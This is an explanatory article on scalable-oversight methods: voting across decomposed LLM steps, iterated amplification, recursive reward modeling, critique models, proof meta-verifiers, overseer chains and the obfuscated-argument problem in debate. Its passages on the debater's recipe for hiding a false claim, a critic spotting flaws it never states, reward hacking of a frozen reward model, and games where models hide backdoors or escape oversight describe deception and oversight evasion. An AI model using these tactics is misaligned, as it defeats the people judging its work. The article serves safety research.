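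EleutherAI, a research group, had OpenAI's GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions from the inside out, and found that accuracy fell steeply as the nesting got deeper. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions, but GPT-3 using this method got only 39% right with two levels of nesting and 17% with three. Decomposition still helped at every depth, and GPT-3 got less than 2% of the deepest expressions right when it answered directly. On word problems, where it first had to work out which calculations to do, GPT-3 scored about as well as chance with or without worked examples.

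### What voting can repair

One remedy is to ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 0.1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million. Every step in a chain of 1,000 is then correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 37% without voting.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a more economical rule. They keep drawing answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

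1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 99.9%, the formula gives these chances that every step in a chain is right:

| Required lead, *k* | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 1,000 times less likely, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if each vote were right only 90% of the time, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

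Voting makes a wrong result more likely when the wrong answer is more common than the right one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong votes all agree, voting until one answer leads by three lowers the chance of a right result to 23%. Requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

### A million steps of a puzzle

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used their voting rule to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

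MAKER gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model saw the previous move, the current position and a two-part strategy: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk to the next peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. It replied with one move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. The system accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. It threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

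This was possible because Meyerson and colleagues knew the decomposition in advance and supplied the strategy, so no call had to plan anything. They also knew the right answer to every step, which let them measure error rates on a sample before paying for the full run. The position and the previous move determine the next move, so a call doesn't need a record of the 500,000 moves before it. Since each step has exactly one right answer, a program can count votes by checking whether two replies match.

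The errors were close to independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But one step of the full puzzle took 18 votes to settle. In two of the wrong replies, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the largest disk for the top one. If most calls had misread the list in the same way, the wrong answer would have won the vote.

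*LEAD* (2026) found this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A few steps are much harder than the others, and the model tends to make the same mistake on them every time, so extra votes lead to the same wrong answer. Accuracy improved when the system also looked several moves ahead at selected points and compared the results. The hard steps therefore needed more context than the model gets when the work is split as finely as possible.

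Errors can also depend on earlier errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in long agent runs, one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Voting at every step can stop a mistake before the next step builds on it, provided the votes are independent.

Steps that combine earlier answers need the same protection. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, compared ways of dividing a sales-tax question among AI workers. In the least divided version, 49 runs failed, and in 30 of those the first error was about which jurisdiction's rules applied. The most finely divided version nearly eliminated that error but still had 46 failures, 39 of which began at the last step, where a worker had to reconcile all the earlier results. Two versions in between had 34 failures each.

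### What must be locally checkable

Amplification relies on the strong version of the factored cognition hypothesis, so the person, or the imitator, must answer the smallest questions and combine the answers correctly. For every question that matters to the result, the current model must already be able to answer the subquestions the person splits it into. Each of these subanswers must be reliable enough to use, or else correctable by a test that exposes errors or by votes that mostly favour the right answer.

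Correcting errors by voting is harder for questions in ordinary language, because good answers may differ. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of the model picks one at random. If the copies cannot recognise each other's good answers, voting cannot bring the chance of a bad answer below 1%. A person would have to judge which answers are acceptable, and that judgment is itself a local check.

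Distillation also requires the trained model to reproduce the combined answers on questions it hasn't seen, which no check of a single step can establish. Meyerson and colleagues avoid this problem by not training a model. They run more than a million steps each time they solve the puzzle, while amplification would try to teach a model to give the solution directly. In a smaller experiment, they also let the models propose the splits, with votes on both the splits and the combined answers. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers.

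Few researchers, if any, seem to be pursuing iterated amplification in its original form. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it briefly under "Other recursive AI assistance", after a longer discussion of debate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still cited it as a proposed mechanism and treated the question of which tasks can usefully be decomposed as open.

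## How does recursive reward modeling make evaluation easier?

Recursive reward modeling splits up the work of evaluating a result, rather than the work of producing it as iterated amplification does. An AI system produces a whole result, such as a novel or a research paper, and a person rates it with help from AI systems trained earlier on easier tasks.

Each round is ordinary training by human feedback with a reward model, which Leike and colleagues propose to repeat in a sequence:

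1. The first agent, A₁, learns a task whose results a person can judge alone.
2. While the second agent, A₂, learns a harder task, A₁ helps the person judge its results.
3. A₂ then helps the person judge the results of A₃, and so on.

A helper might look up background information, summarise long material or solve a small problem the person gives it. The developer could train all the agents at the same time, and they could even be copies of one model.

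Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Without help, a person rating its work would have to read every book. Instead, helpers summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and produces much less text. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can also judge whether the helpers do them well.

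### When is evaluating easier than doing?

The proposal explicitly makes two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what people want accurately enough from their feedback, and the second is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit exceptions to the second. For example, judging a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as answering the question, though they expect evaluation to be easier than answering if the system must also explain its answer.

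The recursion also requires that helping to evaluate a task be easier than doing the task. Otherwise, the helper will be as hard to train as the agent it helps to judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives an example where this condition might fail. Evaluating a plan to deal with climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. The evaluation would then depend on a question as hard as the original one.

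When the condition holds, each level of helpers extends what a person can judge. In the complexity analogy, the new agent proposes a result and the helper replies with whatever matters most for judging it. Each level therefore adds an alternation, as another move does in a debate.

### Aspects and steps

The person still has to make several local checks, which the novel illustrates.

| What the person must be able to judge | In the novel example | What happens otherwise |
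|---|---|---|
| Each helper's report is accurate | The plot summary matches the book | The person rates a plot that the book doesn't have |
| The reports cover everything that matters | No helper's job leaves out, say, originality | Training may make the novels less original |
| The reports justify the overall rating | A good plot makes up for some clumsy prose | The agent learns the wrong balance |

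For the second of these, Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of aspects and another could point out what is missing.

A helper's report can be hard to check because the aspect it covers, though narrow in subject, may run through the whole work. If a helper reports that a character dies in chapter 3 and speaks in chapter 20, a person can confirm the contradiction by reading two passages. To confirm a report that there are no contradictions, the person would have to read the whole book.

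Judging aspects also supports a weaker conclusion than judging the steps of an argument. A proof is correct if every step is valid, and one invalid step is enough to reject it. A novel can have sound grammar, a consistent plot and believable characters and still be dull, or have a weak plot and still be worth reading. So an opponent can't settle the novel's quality by leading a judge to one bad leaf claim, and the person evaluating it has to weigh the reports on its different aspects against each other.

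Reward modeling lets a person judge a result without following the reasoning that produced it. Leike and colleagues contrast this with teaching a system to imitate an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. Someone supervising the reasoning checks those questions and how the answers combine, while someone using reward modeling needs to evaluate only the final estimate. Leike and colleagues expect imitation to produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, but possibly less capable, depending on how well the expert reasons.

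### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried a simplified version of recursive reward modeling on fiction. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book. At each step, it received summaries of the preceding text as context.

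People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries from the model, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. At the lowest level, they judged each summary against the original passage. At higher levels, they judged it against only the summaries the model had received as input, not the book. This saved a lot of time, because reading and summarizing a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

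For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the model's were significantly worse on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events. This lack of coherence can arise whenever a whole is assembled from separate parts.

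Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors from every level below accumulated in the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to tell and wrote that it was for marriage. A judge at the next level reads only the summaries, so they can't detect the mistake.

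Errors also made the judging worse. Judges agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on every level of the tree gave no better results than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy ratings at the higher levels were one of the causes, but they couldn't rule out a bug.

They would have preferred to let judges consult the lower summaries and go back to the book whenever something seemed confused. That would have been closer to Leike and colleagues' proposal, in which a helper's report assists the person without replacing the work. They chose the simpler version partly because their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

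### Critiques as a form of help

In the 2022 critique experiments, also at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues trained one model to summarise what a text says about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. They then asked paid reviewers, who could see both the summary and the original text, to find as many flaws in the summary as possible. Some reviewers worked alone. Others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt or edit them.

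The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who deliberately planted a subtle flaw. Overall, reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers without them.

| Result | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's summaries in which reviewers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
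| Share of planted flaws that reviewers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws suggest that reviewers did not find more flaws just by accepting bad criticisms, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them. These writers also judged the reviewers' other criticisms and considered about the same share valid when reviewers had the critiques (71%) as when they didn't (73%). The critiques did not noticeably change how long the reviewers took.

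However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and even with help the reviewers missed more than half of the planted ones. The task was also easy enough for a person to do alone in about ten minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critiques make people more careful, but weaker evidence that they let people judge work they couldn't judge before.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. Saunders and colleagues did not train the summariser on the assisted ratings, a step that would have completed a round of recursive reward modeling.

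### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help a person only with flaws it describes. To find out how much the model could detect but did not describe, Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries for the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, without describing it. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were.

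The model's direct estimates, given without explanation, led to better choices than its critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. In a separate test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. It did better when it could write more critiques and keep the one it rated most helpful, but never as well as it did with direct estimates.

The model may not have been able to name the flaw in every such case. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could, for example, have recognised the style of a reviewer who tended to write weak summaries. The gap also depended on the task. It appeared in a logic puzzle, but critiques worked better than the estimates in addition and reading comprehension, probably because a program that knew the right answers checked each critique.

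The gap matters most if training rewards a system when people find no flaws in its work. The system could then learn to produce work with flaws that its critic can detect but cannot explain. People would rate this work highly, even though the critic's own estimate indicated that it was flawed.

### Grading proofs and checking the grades

Critics can also invent flaws, and a model can learn to check their claims as well. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. It listed any problems and scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the grader received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

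This left a loophole, because a grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 while reporting an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's reports and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier also helped set the reward, part of the rise could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts. After this stage, a single model both graded proofs and checked reports.

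The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. Shao and colleagues based 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment could earn 1. A fatally flawed proof earned 0.24 if the model correctly explained what was wrong, and 0 if the model gave itself full marks.

Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues could automate much of the labelling. They ran the grader several times on each new proof and used repeated meta-checks to confirm any problems it reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no report contained a confirmed problem, the proof received full marks. These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and they agreed well with experts' judgments in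 spot checks.

But the meta-verifier checks only the problems that a report lists. It is instructed to accept the error analysis in a report that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof has obvious errors. Repeated grading has to catch the errors that a report misses. If each grading has an independent 20% chance of catching a certain error, the chance that 64 gradings all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the grader can't recognise that kind of error, all 64 will miss it. The proof would then receive full marks, and the next version of the grader would learn from it that the error is acceptable.

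With extensive repeated grading, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs, and those that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 gradings. This method suits proofs much better than novels, because a single confirmed error can be enough to determine a proof's score.

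### How an evaluator's error passes upward

In iterated amplification, a wrong subanswer spoils the answers that depend on it. A mistaken evaluator in recursive reward modeling can do further damage because the next agent is trained to get high ratings from it. Suppose the helper that summarises plots usually leaves out contradictions in the subplots. The person misses them and gives the novels high ratings, and the reward model learns to predict those ratings. Training then gives the new agent no reward for keeping its subplots consistent. If the agent later helps to judge other writing, it may overlook the same fault there.

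Training can also make a rare error common. Leike and colleagues cite an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's predicted score kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly valued. Collecting new human ratings during training can correct such errors, but only when the person and the helpers can recognise them.

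When Leike and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, they did not know whether errors would grow from one level to the next. They hoped that using several helpers, or training agents to look for mistakes, would make errors shrink. If every well-trained agent could reliably help train another good one, the argument for trusting the whole sequence would work like a proof by induction.

### Measuring a chain of overseers

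In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a sequence would succeed. In their model, a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability of success for the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities for each step.

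Adding steps makes each one easier but adds more points where oversight can fail. If an overseer has a 30% chance of success across the whole gap in ability, splitting the gap into two equal steps helps only if each step has more than about a 55% chance of success, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30.

Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability with Elo ratings from a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time. But general ratings may not apply directly to a particular game, because a model may be better at some games than others, or better at evading oversight than at providing it. Engels and colleagues therefore had models play four games against each other and worked out separate ratings for the two roles. They then calculated the best number of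 steps for bridging a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

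The figure for Debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. As the gap grows, success levels off near 50% in Debate but generally keeps falling in the other games. The best number of steps rises with the gap in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for some gaps but one is best when the gap is large, because skill at hiding a working backdoor improves faster with ability than skill at spotting one.

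The models played only single steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for whole chains. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, although an overseer deceived at one step may pass its mistake to the next overseer. They also told the models to behave deceptively, so the games don't measure how often a model would try to escape oversight unprompted.

Even a fairly reliable chain becomes risky if developers have to depend on it repeatedly. If each chain independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed in a series of seven is 48%.

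## What happens when an argument is wrong but nobody can find the error?

An honest debater sometimes knows that an argument contains an error but not where it is, so can't lead the judge to it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often cause this deliberately, by splitting a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies it as the main reason why debaters with limited computing power might reach a different result from ideal ones.

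Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take an infeasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often produce such cases.

### The physics debates

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, people debated physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge knew less physics than either. The first judges, recruited online, did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second requirement ensured that the judges would still find the debate problems hard.

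Dishonest debaters first got by on evasion. They avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano responded with a fixed format, in which the debaters state claims, object to each other's claims and then continue with one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Further rules dealt with tricks such as ambiguous wording. None of these rules stopped a debater who used the following recipe:

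1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help your case if everyone accepted it, and that an honest debater might make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
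5. Repeat this many times.

By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that the rules allow them to assume. With enough of these false claims, they can easily defend a false answer.

Barnes and Christiano drew trees of this kind for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In the first tree, the wrong answer, "It speeds up", was supposed to follow from a "yes" to each of two subquestions, which had subquestions of their own. At every early split it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and it seemed hard to find without looking at every node.

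As far as the researchers could tell, they could build a wrong argument with no findable error for every physics problem they had studied. The evidence is informal, since they gave no figures for how often the tactic won and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The tactic also appeared in debates without a fixed format, but its value there was less clear because dishonest debaters had many easier tricks.

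### A number whose factors nobody can find

The simplest illustration from Brown-Cohen and colleagues asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, has any prime factors smaller than itself. Both debaters can easily establish that it does, because a primality test can show that a number has factors without finding them. If 15 were prime, for example, 2¹⁴ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. It leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation shows this without finding the factors 3 and 5. They use a more reliable test of this kind, the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast even for enormous numbers. No polynomial-time method is known for finding the factors themselves, and RSA encryption depends on that.

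Suppose Alice is dishonest and says that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

- The number has no factor below X.
- It has no factor from X upwards, apart from itself.

She chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Whichever claim he disputes, Alice splits that range in two again. She could also split it into a hundred intervals at once, and at most two of them would contain a factor, because RSA-2048 is the product of two primes.

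The judge can settle the leaf claims in this tree, since a computer can quickly divide one number by another. But it takes about 2,048 halvings to reach a single number, and Bob has to guess each time, so his chance of arriving at a factor is about one in a 617-digit number. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, he always knew which half to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than proving that a primality test works. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is therefore a reason to believe it, while Bob's failure to find a factor means very little. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments like Alice's. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because they looked like honest ones.

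### One false leaf in an unpredictable place

A construction in formal logic shows how an error can stay hidden through any number of splits. It relies on the logician's meaning of "implies", under which "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She chooses a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims: "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first one is. Alice then chooses two more statements with even chances, B and C, and uses them to split her claims again. She supports "A" with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A", and she supports "A implies F" in the same way with C. This gives four leaf claims, exactly one of which is false:

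| A | B | C | The false leaf claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | C implies (A implies F) |
| True | Either | False | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| False | True | Either | B implies A |
| False | False | Either | (B implies A) implies A |

If the three statements are independent, each row has a 25% chance. The pattern continues because splitting a true claim this way produces two true claims, while splitting a false claim produces one true claim and one false one. Which of the two is false depends on a new statement that nobody can settle. So each level has twice as many leaves as the one before, but still only one false leaf.

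| Levels | Leaf claims | Chance that one random check finds the false leaf | Checks needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 524,288 |

At fifteen minutes per check, the last figure comes to about 15 years of nonstop work. Alice only has to split the claims Bob disputes, so she makes 20 splits in a debate through all 20 levels.

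The construction is less realistic than the factoring example in one respect. A judge who can't tell whether A, B or C is true can only say that each leaf claim is very probably true. In the factoring example, every leaf is easy to check and only the search is hard.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge can't reject an argument just because it is long and depends on every step, since honest arguments can be like this too. When Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for right answers to their physics problems, the trees had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. A tree for the right answer to the iceberg problem had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. One node in it was badly chosen, and the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on that node. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around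 all the forces on the iceberg.

At the leaves of the honest trees, the debaters hardly disagreed. The largest gap was between claims of about 100% and 96% certainty. A gap this small can decide a debate, because if a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is only 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore concede that each step is very likely right and still say that the whole argument is probably wrong. To favour the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

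The judge thus sees almost the same debate in both cases:

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is right | The conclusion is wrong |
| What the defender says | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| What the opponent says | There is probably a flaw, but I can't tell where | The same |
| What a random check finds | A true claim, every time | A true claim, almost every time |

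Suppose a judge thinks that an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false leaf. The judge checks ten leaves at random and finds nothing wrong. If one leaf were false, the judge would still find nothing wrong 99% of the time, so the judge should now be only 50.2% confident that the argument is sound.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of obfuscation. A dishonest debater's argument differs from the reasoning that led to their real belief, but this is often true of honest debaters too. An expert may reach an answer through instincts and shortcuts, then have to justify them or find a longer argument that the judge can follow.

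The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This fails if the claim is false, or if the honest debater doesn't know whether it's true. It also fails if the honest debater knows it's true only from experience with many similar problems and can't turn that experience into an argument.

### Which arguments can the judge still trust?

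Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE theorem assumes. They had hoped that a model's own compact way of representing a problem would let it pick out the important parts of an argument far too long to write down. After the physics debates, they considered this too optimistic. If debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find them. There are two such cases:

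- The argument is small enough for a search to find even a single flaw.
- The argument is robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many of its steps are wrong.

Random checks are much more likely to expose a wrong conclusion when the argument is robust. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves and its conclusion is wrong. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a false one. If a single false leaf is enough, and only one is false, the chance is 4%.

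Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). MA is like NP, with Merlin writing the proof and Arthur checking it, except that Arthur may use random numbers and has a small chance of being wrong. This is much weaker than what Barnes and Christiano had hoped for. They had extended the theory beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long, by letting debaters question earlier copies of their opponents, but that result also assumed unlimited computing power.

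In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved a related limit for debate protocols that treat human judgment as a black box. The more an argument's conclusion depends on individual subclaims, the more queries any such protocol needs to find a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer even though they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and the expert trusts those concepts because they have worked before. An AI system that has learned from a vast amount of data may be in the same position.

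*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) similarly points out that even if every AI computation has a version that people can check, and that version is only polynomially longer, it may be far too long to use. If the AI takes 10,000 steps and the checkable version takes the cube of that number, the checkable version has a trillion steps.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Or they could look for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer through debate.

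### The same problem in amplification

This problem can occur in iterated amplification even when no participant is dishonest. In reply to a comment on their post, Barnes and Christiano described the equivalent problem in amplification as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits the range of possible factors into very small intervals. For each interval, the model's best guess is that it contains no factor, which is right for all but two of them. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Voting doesn't help, because every copy of the model makes the same guess. If the person had instead split the question into the steps of a primality test, the model could have answered them all, and the result would have been right.

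The person can't always tell a bad tree from a good one without unpacking all of it, since both may contain only plausible answers. It would help if the model answered "I don't know". But if a developer trains it by checking its answers for randomly chosen intervals, "no" will almost always get the full score.

### What could the honest debater do instead?

A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. An expert who has solved many physics problems may find an argument suspicious because they feel that its approach makes things messy and another would be cleaner. A judge can't check that feeling step by step. If the expert can't explain it, an obfuscated argument can escape detection just by looking normal to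 the judge.

Another commenter proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance, in language the judge understands. The opponent could then quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it. Barnes and Christiano accepted that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. The drawback is that the debaters' work grows with the length of the whole argument, whereas they had hoped that a short debate could stand in for an enormous tree. This again limits debate to problems in MA. If debaters can write everything down, a developer could even skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate human judges check every step. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, also has the debaters write everything out but asks people to check very little of it.

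*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a different reply. In the factoring example, Alice doesn't know which intervals contain a factor, so her only knowing lie is the claim that she can answer this kind of question. Bob can test that claim by multiplying two large primes and asking a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes, so he can prove Alice wrong if she bluffs.

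To use this test, Bob must be able to create problems with known answers, and Alice must be unable to distinguish them from the real ones. A small change in the type of problem can make the first condition much harder to meet. Hash functions, which scramble an input into an output that is hard to reverse, are an example. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can choose an input and compute its output. But if the output must have a special form, as in the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve, creating even one solved example can take Bob as much searching as solving the puzzle.

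Another difficulty, which a commenter raised, is that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the test question and still claim to know the answers in the real debate. Bob would have to show that the two problems are similar enough for her ignorance of one to count against her on the other. According to the reply, nobody had found a useful way to define that similarity, so the protocol remained incomplete. Prover-estimator debate no longer requires Bob to find the flaw, so it doesn't need test questions.

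This matters more if strong obfuscated arguments are common. The same discussion gives some reason to hope they aren't, because to hide an error well, a debater has to spread the suspicion over many leaves without contradicting themselves, which may be difficult outside special cases like factoring. Weaker forms are probably common. If someone asks for the best design for a bridge, Alice may present the best she has found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Bob can often respond by working longer and showing a better design. Factoring doesn't allow such gradual progress, because a search produces almost nothing useful until it finds a factor.

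### Can language models find the errors?

Recent tests have mostly measured how well models find mistakes that nobody has tried to hide. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in long agent runs. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on general computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, though each tended either to raise false alarms or to miss real failures. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a smaller gap between detecting errors and locating the first one. Its strongest model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time, possibly because one early mistake causes many later ones and is hard to pick out among them.

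So a model can often recognise that something has gone wrong without being able to say where, even when nobody is trying to confuse it. But people could find these mistakes. Two annotators working separately usually agreed on where each run first went wrong, and a small model trained on their labels was better at finding the mistakes than all six large models. Similar training wouldn't help Bob work out which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048.

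Newer models also seem better at finding errors in reasoning. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for errors in reasoning that had led to wrong answers, without seeing the right answers. A second OpenAI model reviewed 48 of the places it marked and confirmed an error in 42 of them. The review didn't measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed, and two models from the same company may overlook the same things.

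None of these three studies had a model build an argument with a flaw that its opponent couldn't find. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) came closer to the original problem by training a pair of small models under the rules of prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to resist obfuscation. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information, and didn't learn to argue truthfully. But the debates were about reading-comprehension questions, and the evidence was always in the passage. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about how hard it is to train models under these rules than about whether the rules can stop a capable debater from hiding an error.

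## Can an honest debater win without more computing power than a dishonest one?

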